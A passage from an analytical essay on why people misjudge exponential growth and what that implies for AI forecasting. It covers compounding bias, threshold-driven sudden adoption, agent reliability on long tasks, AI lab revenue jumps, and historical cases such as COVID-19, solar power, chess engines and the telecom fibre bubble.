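Levy and Tasoff, Cordes and colleagues, and Schonger and Sele each wrote their own questions, collected their own data and found large underestimates, so the evidence for the bias doesn't depend on any one early study.

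The size of the underestimate is much less certain. Suppose something triples every year for five years, growing 243-fold. With α at 1 and β at 0.20, the formula from the 1970s implies that people would expect it to grow only threefold. Levy and Tasoff's formula, with their average score of 0.65, implies that people would expect 68-fold growth. Levy and Tasoff asked about savings, so their formula may not hold at such high growth rates. Even so, the two estimates are too far apart for anyone to use either one to correct public expectations of AI.

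### What carries over to AI

AI forecasters have charts, spreadsheets and plenty of time, while most of these participants had to rely on intuition. A forecaster can calculate what five years of tripling amounts to.

Mathematical training may not be enough to keep people from underestimating compound growth if they don't do the calculation. Wagenaar and Sagaria found that training made no difference, but Ciccione and colleagues found that people who knew more mathematics underestimated less. In Vilnius, computer science students did no better than language students at first, but they learned more from the lesson.

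Calculators also help less when a problem has several parts. The world's stock of AI chips is the sum of many years of sales, each larger than the last. A savings plan has the same mathematical form, because each year's contribution has had a different length of time to grow, and most of the German students got savings-plan questions wrong even with a calculator. Forecasters who build a proper model can avoid this mistake, but a manager or politician who glances at a chart may well not.

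There is some evidence that the bias matters outside the laboratory, where people can use any tools they like. Levy and Tasoff cite a survey in which Americans who understood compounding had about $50,000 more in retirement savings than otherwise similar people who ignored it. This is only a correlation, but it fits the finding that the people who most need help with compound growth are the least likely to seek it.

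A low forecast can also come from expecting growth to slow. Suppose a measure of AI stands at 10 and has been tripling every year, and someone predicts it will reach 500 in five years. If the tripling continues, it will reach 2,430. The forecaster may have misjudged the compounding, or may have calculated correctly but expect growth to slow to an average of about 2.2× a year, and we can't tell which from the forecast alone.

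Some participants may also have doubted that the growth would continue. People often predict too little change for both rising and falling trends, perhaps because many trends they have seen levelled off. Schonger and Sele note that most exponential processes eventually run into limits. A pollution index that goes from 3 to 22,026 in nine years is hard to believe, and a participant might reasonably refuse to predict it. But such doubts don't explain errors on questions that fix the interest rate, or false memories of last week's case numbers.

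Telling an arithmetic error from a reasonable doubt requires asking a forecaster where a measure now at 10 would be in five years if it tripled every year, and how likely it is to keep tripling. Someone who answers 500 to the first question has made an arithmetic error and should revise the forecast after seeing the calculation. If they answer 2,430 but still predict 500, they expect something to slow AI down, and psychological research can't show whether they are right.

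## How steady growth produces sudden effects

A forecaster can correctly calculate how large a quantity will be in five years without knowing whether it will change anything, because that depends on thresholds. The economic historian Paul David used thresholds to explain why farmers were slow to buy mechanical reapers for harvesting grain. A reaper cost the same on a small farm as on a large one, so it paid for itself only above a certain acreage. Hall's *Innovation and Diffusion* (2004) recounts David's findings that American farmers waited until labour became expensive enough to justify the machine, and that small fields divided by hedgerows further slowed its adoption in Britain.

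### From one task to many

Suppose a company pays people to check invoices and will switch to software once the software is good enough. It automates nothing below that threshold and the whole task above it. If the software's capability has to grow by a factor of R and multiplies by g each year, the switch comes after

ln R / ln g years

If software must become 1,000 times more capable before a company can use it, and its capability grows 4-fold a year, it will take about five years to get there. After four years, it has reached only about a quarter of the required level, and the company still isn't using it. Falling costs work the same way. If the cost of a job fell 13-fold a year, as the cost of a fixed benchmark score has, the job would go from ten times too expensive to affordable in about 11 months.

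An economy contains many tasks with different thresholds. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by the compute a machine needs to perform them. The most demanding task that machines can do at a given time marks the frontier of automation, which rises exponentially. Machines can do the tasks up to the frontier, so how the share of tasks they can do changes over time depends on how the thresholds are distributed.

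Suppose the capability levels that tasks require form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. About 16% of tasks then require less than a tenth of the median level, and another 16% require more than ten times it. Capability must grow 100-fold to raise the share of tasks passed from 16% to 84%. At 4× a year, that takes ln 100 / ln 4, or 3.3 years.

| Years from midpoint | Capability relative to the middle threshold | Share of tasks passed | Gain over the past year |
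|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1/256 | 0.8% | 0.7 points |
| −3 | 1/64 | 3.5% | 2.7 points |
| −2 | 1/16 | 11% | 8 points |
| −1 | 1/4 | 27% | 16 points |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 23 points |
| +1 | 4 | 73% | 23 points |
| +2 | 16 | 89% | 16 points |
| +3 | 64 | 96% | 8 points |

Capability quadruples from each row to the next, yet the share of tasks passed follows an S-curve. Someone watching only this share would see almost no change for years, and then see half of all tasks pass their thresholds within about two years. If capability grew by 3% a year, the rise would be gradual, and the share would take 156 years to go from 16% to 84%.

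The spread of the thresholds matters as much as the growth rate. At 4× a year, the same change would take 19 months if one standard deviation were a factor of 3, and 6.6 years if it were a factor of 100. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, has a setting for this spread called the "FLOP gap", which is the distance, in powers of ten, between the compute at which AI starts to automate many more tasks and the compute at which it can do them all. *GATE* spreads the thresholds evenly across that gap, so automation rises in a straight line when compute grows exponentially. At 4× a year, a gap of two powers of ten takes 3.3 years to cross, and a gap of four takes 6.6. Users can try a wide range of values because the true one is very uncertain.

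Some distributions of thresholds produce no burst. In one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, there is a long tail of increasingly demanding tasks, and steady exponential growth automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks in each period. Exponential growth therefore produces a sudden effect only if many thresholds lie close together.

The reaper offers some support for the model. *The Mechanization of Reaping in Nineteenth-Century Ontario* added variation in farm size to David's model and reproduced the reaper's S-shaped adoption between 1850 and 1870. Improvements to the machine explained more of the rise in adoption than larger farms or shifts in wages and other costs. But an S-curve is weak evidence for thresholds because, as Hall notes, the same curve appears if everyone would benefit equally from a technology and people hear about it from their neighbours at different times.

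*Beyond the Threshold* (1995) challenged the farm-size threshold. A surprising number of small farmers bought reapers early, and local markets and cooperative exchanges for reaper services helped the machine spread. Farmers who could share a reaper or hire out its services didn't need enough land of their own to justify one. AI companies sell access to their models by the token, so a small firm can also avoid most of the fixed cost.

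### Dates are easier to forecast than levels

When growth is fast, a large error in the estimated threshold changes the date of reaching it only slightly. If the true threshold is ten times higher than expected, the trend reaches it ln 10 / ln g years later, where g is the annual growth factor. Growing from a tenth of the threshold to the full threshold takes the same amount of time.

| Annual growth | Delay from a tenfold error, or time from a tenth of the threshold to the threshold |
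|---|---|
| 3% | 78 years |
| 2× | 3.3 years |
| 4× | 1.7 years |
| 10× | 1 year |

Fast growth makes it easier to forecast when a measure will pass a threshold, for the same reason that it leaves people little time to react. If a measure grows 4× a year and is at 1% of its threshold when a student starts a four-year degree, it will pass the threshold before the student graduates.

Errors in the growth rate also do much more damage to forecasts of levels than to forecasts of dates. Someone who expects growth of 3× a year when the true figure is 5× will underestimate the level after five years by a factor of 13, but will predict a thousandfold increase only two years too late (after 6.3 years instead of 4.3). A two-year error is serious for a government planning a training programme, but it's much easier to plan around than a 13-fold error.

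These results hold only if growth stays fast until the threshold. If growth fell to 1.2× a year just before a measure reached the estimated threshold, a true threshold ten times higher would delay the date by nearly 13 years. The results also require a reasonably good estimate of the threshold. If estimates of the compute needed for a task differ by a factor of a million, the dates they imply will be ten years apart even at 4× a year.

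### Reliability as a threshold

Many jobs consist of long sequences of steps, and one mistake can spoil the result. If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, a task of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to show that the longest task a system can complete with a success rate of s is about ln s / ln p steps.

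| Success rate per step | Success rate on 100 steps | Longest task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps |

Raising a system's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% barely changes its score on a test of single steps, but it lets the system complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. A buyer who needs 100-step tasks to succeed nine times in ten would find the system of little value at 99% but usable at 99.9%. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that tests of short tasks can give a false impression of slowing progress.

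However, steps are often not independent. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, was almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. If each step had been independent and 99% accurate, 86% of attempts would still have been free of errors after 15 turns.

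Part of the reason was that errors led to more errors. When the researchers planted mistakes in a model's record of its earlier answers, it made more mistakes later. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not. One of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

Errors can also do less damage than the formula implies, because an agent that notices a mistake can fix it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that newer models were much better at adapting after mistakes, while older ones tended to repeat failed actions.

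Ord (2025) found in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that METR's early results roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute that the task would take a human. On that assumption, the tasks that an agent can complete 99% of the time are about a seventieth as long as those it can complete half the time. If the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles every seven months, they reach 99% reliability at a given task length about four years after they reach 50%.

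Hamilton (2026) reanalysed the data and persuaded Ord to drop his assumption that agents fail at a constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, so they do better on very long tasks than his first model implied, but worse on short ones.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the data can't establish that an agent's failure rate falls as it works through a task. If some tasks are harder than others, agents fail early on the hard ones, and the average failure rate falls even if the rate within each task is constant. Repeated attempts suggest that these differences in difficulty are large. Zhao cites a finding that when METR ran a model several times on the same task, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with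 about 60% expected if they were independent. Retrying may therefore help less than it would if attempts were independent.

In four experiments with two open models, Zhao also found that the models were less accurate on the first steps of a task when asked for twice as many steps, even though those first steps were the same in both versions. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to cause the largest part of the drop. A model may therefore be less accurate on even the first step of a 100-step task than on the same step given alone.

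These disputes matter most at high reliability. Ord notes that two curves fit METR's data about equally well but imply task lengths at 99% success that differ 20-fold. If task length doubles every seven months, the curves' dates for reaching a given length at that success rate are about two and a half years apart. METR doesn't have enough tasks to measure even 95% success with confidence. For this reason, the cognitive scientist Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* to treating rapid growth in 50% time horizons as evidence that systems are becoming reliable.

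### Gradual gains across thousands of work tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) looked for sudden jumps in what AI can do at work. The researchers gave 41 language models examples of more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government database of occupations. Workers with relevant experience judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits.

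One study found that AI improved gradually across most kinds of work. The best models' success rate on tasks that take a person about 1.5 hours rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Across tasks of different lengths, success rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

In the same data, the length of task that models could complete at a given success rate grew exponentially, doubling every 2.7 months, much faster than METR's seven months. Success depended only weakly on length, falling by about 7 percentage points when a task took ten times as long. A small rise in success at every length therefore greatly increased the length of task at which models succeeded 60% of the time. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates, because when success barely depends on length, the doubling time can be short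 even if hardly any more work can be automated.

Success depended on task length about four times as steeply in METR's software tasks as in office work, which is closer to a sudden change from failure to success. Mertens and colleagues calculated that only implausibly large errors in their task lengths could explain this difference. They think it may come from the kind of work, since METR's tasks usually have one correct result while office work allows many acceptable answers.

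This is better evidence than an assumed bell curve, but it leaves out some of the work where thresholds are likely to be sharpest. The models received all the information they needed in one prompt and answered in at most 700 words, so the tasks did not require editing files or using other software over many steps. The data also end before the coding agents of November 2025.

Gradual gains in success rates can lead to sudden adoption if buyers insist on high reliability. Throughout the study, the best models could reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about five minutes or less. A company that required 80% reliability would have had little use for them on longer work, even as their success rates steadily rose.

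### OpenAI's revenue before and after ChatGPT

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was a niche product that brought in at most tens of millions of dollars a year. OpenAI's revenue in 2022 was only $28 million. The company released ChatGPT that November and began charging for a premium version in February 2023. The Information reported that OpenAI was earning more than $80 million a month by August. By the end of the year, its annualized revenue had passed $1.6 billion.

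The compute used to train leading models grew about fivefold a year throughout this period. If ordinary users found the product worthwhile only above a certain quality, the threshold model would produce a long stretch of low revenue followed by a jump. The later slowdown also fits the model. Epoch AI's *OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) puts growth at 3.2× a year from the end of 2023 to August 2025.

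OpenAI's own forecasts were too low. The company had expected $200 million of revenue in 2023, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). By August of that year, its revenue was running at $1 billion a year. Even without further growth, the last five months of the year would have brought in twice the forecast. The forecast implied a sevenfold increase in a year, so OpenAI hadn't assumed linear growth. Fortune (2023) reported that the company had also expected to reach $1 billion a year by 2024, so its forecast of when it would reach that level was much closer than its forecast of 2023 revenue.

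The rival explanation is that ChatGPT was a one-off product success. OpenAI had previously sold its models mainly to software developers, who had to build their own products around them. ChatGPT let anyone use a model by typing into a web page, and OpenAI then started charging for a better version. Even if this counts as crossing a threshold of convenience, nobody could have predicted when it would happen by extending a chart of training compute.

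### Revenue after coding agents improved

The second case began in November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released improved models. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote that models had become incrementally better in a way that "tips across an invisible capability line", after which they could solve many harder coding problems. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising in a roughly straight line since 2024. If coding agents had passed a threshold, one would expect revenue to jump even while benchmark scores rose steadily.

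Other accounts give more credit to the product. SemiAnalysis' *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* credits Anthropic's coding agent, which reads and edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. *November Inflection* (2026) credits Opus 4.5 and Claude Code together. Marcus thinks much of the recent progress came from adding tools such as code interpreters and automatic checks to the models, not from making the models larger.

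If the underlying models had passed a general threshold, companies with similar models should have benefited at about the same time. Willison credited models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, but Anthropic's run rate rose by about $21 billion in the first quarter and OpenAI's by only about $4 billion. That supports the product explanation, though Anthropic's way of counting revenue exaggerates the gap. OpenAI's run rate then rose from about $25 billion to over $40 billion by August, which could mean it was catching up after passing the same threshold.

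The two explanations are partly compatible. A coding agent that makes too many mistakes is not worth using even if its interface works well, and a capable model earns little until somebody builds a product around it. If capability determines when a sudden effect occurs, extending the capability trend should give a useful estimate of the date, but if the product does, the date also depends on what a few companies decide to build.

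You and Bye suggest that both jumps in revenue may have been temporary, with growth settling down after each one. On this view, total revenue follows a series of stacked S-curves, each starting when AI becomes good enough for a new group of tasks. Growth could stay fast if AI can soon do the next group, or slow sharply if that takes much longer, and we can't tell which will happen from the current group's revenue.

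### Thresholds that people identify afterwards

The most serious weakness of the threshold model is that people usually identify a threshold only after AI has passed it. By January 2026, according to LeadDev, many developers believed that AI coding had reached an inflection point. *November Inflection*, published in May, includes a programmer's account of writing their last line of code by hand in late 2025 without realising it was the last. Even in hindsight, the threshold is hard to place. Willison's January post lists GPT-5.2 as OpenAI's contribution to the shift, but Willison's page collecting posts on the subject lists GPT-5.1.

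A threshold model can explain almost any outcome if its thresholds are chosen in hindsight. Any jump in revenue can be attributed to AI passing a threshold, and if revenue doesn't jump, the threshold can be placed further ahead. David's model was easier to test because historians could compare the acreage at which a reaper should have paid for itself with the acreage of farmers who actually bought one. *Beyond the Threshold* challenged the model by making this comparison.

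A fair test for AI would have to name a task, the success rate and cost at which buyers will adopt AI for it, and the date when current trends should reach that threshold. A company can identify a task and its threshold by trying AI on its own work, but the result applies only to that task at that company. You and Bye name large projects and white-collar work outside coding as possible next thresholds, but give no required success rate or date for either.

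## Past cases of fast growth misjudged in both directions

People usually choose historical analogies, like thresholds, after they know the outcome. Those who expect AI to catch the world unprepared often mention the early weeks of COVID-19 or the rise of solar power, while those who expect a slowdown prefer the internet boom of the 1990s or aircraft, which stopped getting much faster decades ago. Retelling has made several of these stories simpler than the events were, and a few support both sides.

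### COVID-19 in early 2020

On 26 February 2020, President Donald Trump told reporters that the United States had 15 cases of COVID-19 and that the number would soon be "close to zero". His count left out about 45 people with the disease whom the government had flown home from Asia. By the end of March, 34 days later, the total had grown from about 60 confirmed cases to more than 180,000, doubling roughly every three days. Infections probably grew more slowly, because the country had too few working tests in February to find most of them.

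In January, epidemiologists had already estimated from the outbreak in Wuhan that each patient infected two or more others and that cases doubled about once a week. The day before Trump spoke, Nancy Messonnier of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned that the virus would spread in American communities and that only the timing was uncertain. Officials had the forecast but disagreed about whether to believe it.

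It was much harder to know when the growth would slow. Italy's civil protection department counted 229 cases on 24 February and 9,172 on 9 March, the day the government announced a national lockdown. If cases had kept doubling every three days, the count would have passed Italy's population of 60 million by mid-April, when it was actually about 170,000. Italy's first wave slowed long before the virus ran out of people to infect, because people stopped meeting each other, partly in response to forecasts of what would happen otherwise. A reasonable forecast can therefore turn out wrong because people act on it.

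### Solar power

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, publishes a World Energy Outlook every year. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra became known for a chart that compares the solar installations projected in successive Outlooks with what the world installed. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how each new edition started from the latest, higher figure and then projected roughly constant annual installations.

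The 2018 edition was even more cautious. Its main scenario had annual solar additions falling to 90 gigawatts (GW) by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world added 664 GW in 2025, more than seven times the amount projected for 2035.

Defenders of the Outlook usually say that it contains scenarios, which work out the consequences of stated policies, and not forecasts. pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) quotes a critic who complained that this defence excuses any error, and notes that the IEA described the underlying model as designed to replicate how energy markets work. The defence has some merit, since governments kept adding policies that earlier scenarios could not include. But the IEA's short-term forecasts had the same problem. Carbon Brief's *'Exceptional new normal'*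 (2021) found that the agency's forecast of wind and solar additions for 2021 was nearly 40% higher than its forecast for the same year 12 months earlier.

A peer-reviewed study, *Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?*, checked every Outlook from 1993 to 2022. According to pv magazine's summary, it found that projections of total energy demand had been largely accurate, while those for renewables, especially solar, had been far too low. The agency's modellers did badly specifically on the part of the system that was growing exponentially.

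Falling costs drove much of solar power's growth. *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports the drop using figures from the International Renewable Energy Agency. Cheaper panels attracted more buyers, and larger orders helped manufacturers cut costs further. Nobody could have known in 2010 exactly how far this would go, but a forecaster who has to raise the starting point every year has good evidence that the assumed trend is wrong.

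Astral Codex Ten includes the solar projections in a "hall of fame" of predictions that growth would level off sooner than it did. Solar deployment no longer grows at the same rate every year, although the blog says it does. Annual additions grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026).

New solar installations will probably fall in 2026. Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, reports that the IEA expects 547 GW, down from the 634 GW it counted for 2025. The main cause is a Chinese reform that makes solar and wind producers sell at market prices, which are much lower than what they used to get. Some large markets are also becoming saturated, and operators there have to switch solar plants off for more hours to protect the grid.

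The research firm BloombergNEF knew about the reform and predicted a decline, but a smaller one than it now expects. In 2025 it forecast that global additions would shrink in 2026 and that Chinese additions would fall by 14%, as Energy Connects' *Global Solar Growth Set to Slow for First Time, BNEF Says* (2025) reported. It now expects Chinese additions to fall by 37%. In August 2026 it still expected 649 GW of global additions that year, but it has since cut that forecast to 556 GW.

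The IEA's solar forecast for 2030 is 632 GW, almost exactly the level of 2025. The agency wrongly predicted flat growth for years, but this time BloombergNEF has a similar figure (658 GW), and growth had already been slowing for two years. The IEA's record is a reason to suspect that its forecast is low, but it doesn't show that solar will start growing quickly again.

### Horses and chess players

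In *Horses*, a short talk published in December 2025, Andy Jones, one of the first researchers at Anthropic, compares AI with engines and chess programs. He argues that engines improved steadily but became equivalent to horses suddenly. Engines improved by 20% a decade for two centuries, he says, with no effect on horses for the first 120 years. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared.

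The number of horses and mules on US farms took four decades to fall by nearly 90%. US agricultural statistics show about 25 million in 1920, 19 million in 1930, just under 8 million in 1950 and 3 million in 1960. Between 1930 and 1950, the number fell by about 60%.

A growth rate of 20% a decade also can't explain the decline by itself, because engines would have improved only about twofold in 40 years. Either nearly all the jobs that horses did had thresholds within a factor of two of each other, or the general quality of engines was the wrong measure. The second is more likely. Steam engines took over pumping, factories and long-distance transport, but railways also created work for horses, which carried goods to and from stations. Petrol engines replaced horses because they were small and cheap enough for cars, trucks and tractors. Somebody who extended a chart of steam engine performance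 in 1880 could not have used it to predict when that would happen.

Chess is a better case for Jones's argument, because people and programs can play each other and so share one scale. In the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the available points, with a draw counting as half. Jones puts the improvement of chess programs at 50 Elo points a year since 1985. He adds that a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90% ten years later.

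These figures are inconsistent. A 90% score requires a lead of 382 rating points, so falling from 90% to 10% takes a swing of about 763 points, or 15 years at 50 points a year. After ten years, the grandmaster would still score about 34%. The starting date is also too late. IBM's Deep Blue had already beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, and in 2006 his successor, Vladimir Kramnik, lost to a program running on ordinary PC hardware.

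Even with these corrections, steady progress did fairly quickly turn the programs from likely losers into likely winners. A gain of 50 Elo points multiplies the ratio of the program's expected score to the human's by about 1.33, so steady gains in Elo points mean exponential growth in that ratio. Faster hardware and better search kept the ratings rising, and by the late 1980s anyone with the ratings of the best programs and the best human players could have extended the trend to estimate roughly when the programs would overtake the humans.

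Earlier forecasters had made the opposite mistake and overestimated progress in computer chess. In 1958, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took nearly 40 years for one to beat the champion in a match. In 1968, the Scottish chess master David Levy bet that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won. Whether chess counts as a case of overestimated or underestimated progress therefore depends on whether one starts with forecasts from the 1950s or the 1980s.

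Jones's own job changed faster than either. In 2024, he and other experienced staff at Anthropic answered about 4,000 questions a month from new employees. The company's model, Claude, began answering some of them that December, and within six months Jones was getting 80% fewer questions. By then Claude was answering 30,000 a month, probably because people ask more when answers are immediate and easy to get. This is an example of a threshold, but it concerns one task at a company that builds the model and had strong reasons to use it.

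### Internet traffic and the excess of fibre

In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce reported in *The Emerging Digital Economy* that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, an estimate it credited to UUNET, one of the largest companies carrying that traffic. At that rate, traffic would grow about 12.5× a year.

In *Growth of the Internet* (2001), Coffman and Odlyzko gathered what data they could on traffic over the main long-distance links in the United States. The figures up to 1994 come from a publicly funded network that measured its traffic precisely, and the later ones are Coffman and Odlyzko's estimates. The growth factors below use the midpoint where they give a range.

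| December | Traffic (terabytes a month) | Average annual growth factor over the past two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | – |
| 1992 | 4.4 | 2.1× |
| 1994 | 16.3 | 1.9× |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 9.6× |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 2.1× |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 2.1× |

The claim had been roughly true in 1995 and 1996, when the Web brought in the general public, but traffic growth had fallen back to about 2× a year by 1997. If traffic had grown 12.5× a year from the end of 1996, it would have reached about 37 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000, more than 1,000 times the actual level.

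Simple arithmetic could have shown that internet traffic was not doubling every three months. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* starts from the well-measured traffic of 1994 and doubles it at that rate. By the end of 2000, each of 500 million users would have been receiving about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most users at the time had modems that could handle at most 28,000 bits per second, and they were typically online for less than an hour a day.

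Better estimates were available. Coffman and Odlyzko had reported in 1998 that internet traffic was doubling each year, and some consulting firms reached similar figures. Another firm, RHK, estimated that traffic was tripling each year, which was still far below the popular claim. But in late 2000 the head of the network company Level 3 told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months, as proof that the supply of fibre could not meet demand.

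Many engineers at the largest networks knew that UUNET's claim was false. Odlyzko collected their recollections in 2010 for a mailing list of network operators, in *off-topic: summary on Internet traffic growth myths*. They recalled dismissing the claim in private but keeping quiet in public. Some did not want to criticise one of their own in front of outsiders. Others found the claim useful, because nobody looked closely at requests for new equipment if the internet was growing that fast. AT&T's internet unit was telling customers that traffic grew tenfold a year until Odlyzko, who also worked at AT&T, showed its managers at the end of 2000 that this was wrong. Many of them seemed disappointed, although his figures meant that AT&T, whose traffic was growing about 4× a year, was gaining market share.

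People at smaller companies tended to believe the claim, and they had some reason to. One recalled traffic growing 1,000-fold in two years. A small network that is winning customers can grow that fast for a while even if the internet as a whole only doubles. Inferring a whole industry's growth from its fastest-growing firms is risky, including in AI.

The cause of the 1997 slowdown also misled people. Growth slowed partly because equipment makers and local telephone companies could not supply links fast enough. As they caught up in 1997 and 1998, capacity grew very quickly, which made the claim about traffic look more credible. An observer could easily have taken the rapid installation of equipment for evidence of demand.

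Odlyzko estimates in *What caused the telecom crash* that investors paid for a fivefold increase in the length of long-distance fibre in the United States from the end of 1997 to the end of 2001. Better equipment raised the capacity of each fibre about 100-fold over the same period, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

That fourfold increase may look odd when internet traffic was doubling every year, which makes 16-fold in four years. But in 1997 the internet used only about 10% of long-distance bandwidth. Private data lines and similar services used 45% and grew 40% a year, and voice calls used the other 45% and grew 10% a year. If those rates held for four years, total demand would be

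0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 4.0

times its starting level. Odlyzko lists two mistakes behind the crash: assuming an astronomical growth rate for the internet, and applying that rate to the whole network. With growth of 12.5× a year, the internet's tenth of the network alone would have raised demand about 2,500-fold, and a 500-fold increase in capacity would have been far too small. The investors' plans made sense if the growth rate was right, and almost nobody had checked it.

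The excess of fibre also produced doubtful statistics. After the crash, analysts repeated that only 5% of fibre was "lit", meaning connected to working equipment, and that networks used only 3% of their active capacity. In Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?*, representatives of the fibre maker OFS dispute both figures, which they blame on pessimistic assumptions and a misreading of the research. OFS had fibre to sell, so its view is not neutral either. But unused fibre is a poor measure of waste, because digging a trench costs far more than putting extra strands into it, and carriers therefore normally install more than they need.

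The idea that supply creates demand was partly true. In May 1998, the British academic network JANET doubled the capacity of its congested transatlantic link. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily records and found that traffic had risen by less than a third, although JANET had announced that users were quickly filling the new capacity.

Internet traffic kept roughly doubling each year until at least 2003, even as companies that had built networks for much faster growth went bankrupt. A technology can therefore keep growing exponentially and still ruin investors who expected it to grow faster.

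### Airspeed and clock speeds

The official airspeed record rose by about 6% a year between 1945 and 1965, from 975 km/h to 3,331 km/h. At that rate, aircraft would have reached the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity by about 2006. Instead, the US Air Force's SR-71 spy plane raised the record by another 6% in total, to about 3,530 km/h in 1976, and no crewed jet has officially beaten it since.

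Astral Codex Ten explains the airspeed record as a series of S-curves, with a new kind of engine taking over as each older one reached its limits. On this account, the last kind topped out at around 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. A good engineer could have predicted that limit, and a good economist could have predicted that nobody would pay to go beyond it.

The economic half of that explanation deserves more weight. The SR-71's 3,500 km/h was roughly the fastest speed air forces would pay for once satellites could take pictures and missiles could outrun any aircraft. People could fly faster, since the X-15, a rocket plane, flew at more than twice that speed in 1967. Airlines had even less use for such speeds, because supersonic airliners burned a lot of fuel and made too much noise. The engineering limits were fairly predictable by the 1960s, but the lack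 of buyers was harder to predict. Airspeed is a weaker example of a failed forecast than the others here, because the familiar chart shows only the records, not anyone's predictions.

Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, is a clearer case. Intel's first Pentium ran at up to 66 megahertz in 1993, and the Pentium 4 ran at 1.5 gigahertz in 2000, an increase of about 1.5× a year. In early 2001, the Intel executive Pat Gelsinger told a conference of chip designers to expect 10 to 30 gigahertz by 2010. But the Pentium 4 reached only 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, and Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz version. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop chips reached only about 6 gigahertz, in short bursts.

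Heat limited how far clock speeds could rise. A chip's switching power increases in proportion to its clock speed and to the square of its voltage. As engineers made transistors smaller, they also lowered the voltage, which kept the heat from each square centimetre under control. By the mid-2000s, transistors leaked so much current even when switched off that engineers could not lower the voltage much further, and raising the clock speed made chips hotter.

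In the same speech, Gelsinger warned that if designs did not change, chips would soon give off as much heat for their size as a nuclear reactor. He was right about the physical limit but expected engineers to get around it, as they had many times before.

Anyone who forecast clock speeds from the old trend was badly wrong after 2004. But transistors continued to shrink, and manufacturers used the extra ones to put several processors on each chip. Software that could split its work into parallel parts kept getting faster, and the chips that train AI models rely on this kind of work. A forecast of the number of calculations per chip would have done much better than one of clock speeds.

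### Why a list of cases gives no base rate

Each of these cases is famous because somebody was badly wrong. Suppose forecasters judge 1,000 fast-growing trends, get 900 of them about right, underestimate 50 and overestimate the other 50. Someone could write a persuasive book using only the underestimates, and a sceptic could write an equally persuasive one using only the overestimates, although the forecasters had no bias in either direction. Both books would leave out the 900 trends judged about right, because nobody found them interesting.

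The hall of fame in Astral Codex Ten consists entirely of forecasts that had a trend flattening too early, including United Nations projections in which falling birth rates were always about to level off. The list is good evidence against assuming that a slowdown is always due soon. But Coffman and Odlyzko give examples of the opposite error in telecommunications, where expected growth never came. Companies tried several times to sell video telephones in the last four decades of the 20th century, but customers did not want them. Other network services that once looked extremely promising never became more than marginal.

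Coffman and Odlyzko also describe a correct forecast that exponential growth would slow. The number of modems in the United States grew about 60% a year from 1965 to 1970, to more than 150,000. Had that rate continued, there would have been 200 billion by the end of 2000. Forecasters around 1970, with only a few years of data, expected growth to slow to between 25% and 30% a year, and it apparently did. Hardly anyone remembers this forecast, because nobody lost a fortune or suffered a shock.

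The same case can also support different lessons at different times. In 2023, when annual solar additions grew by 85%, the IEA's old projections looked far too low. If additions stay near their 2025 level until 2030, its newer flat projections will look sensible, and people may cite solar as a warning against extending trends. In 1995, internet traffic grew much faster than the telecommunications industry expected, but a few years later it grew much more slowly than expected.

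The cases can still show that a particular mistake is possible. The fibre boom shows that an industry can believe a false growth rate for years despite public evidence against it, and chess shows that steady progress can overtake experts within a couple of decades. But the cases can't show how often either happens. Working that out would take a list of forecasts chosen before the outcomes were known. Researchers have tried to do this in a few statistical studies of many technologies.

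## Why early data do not show when growth will slow

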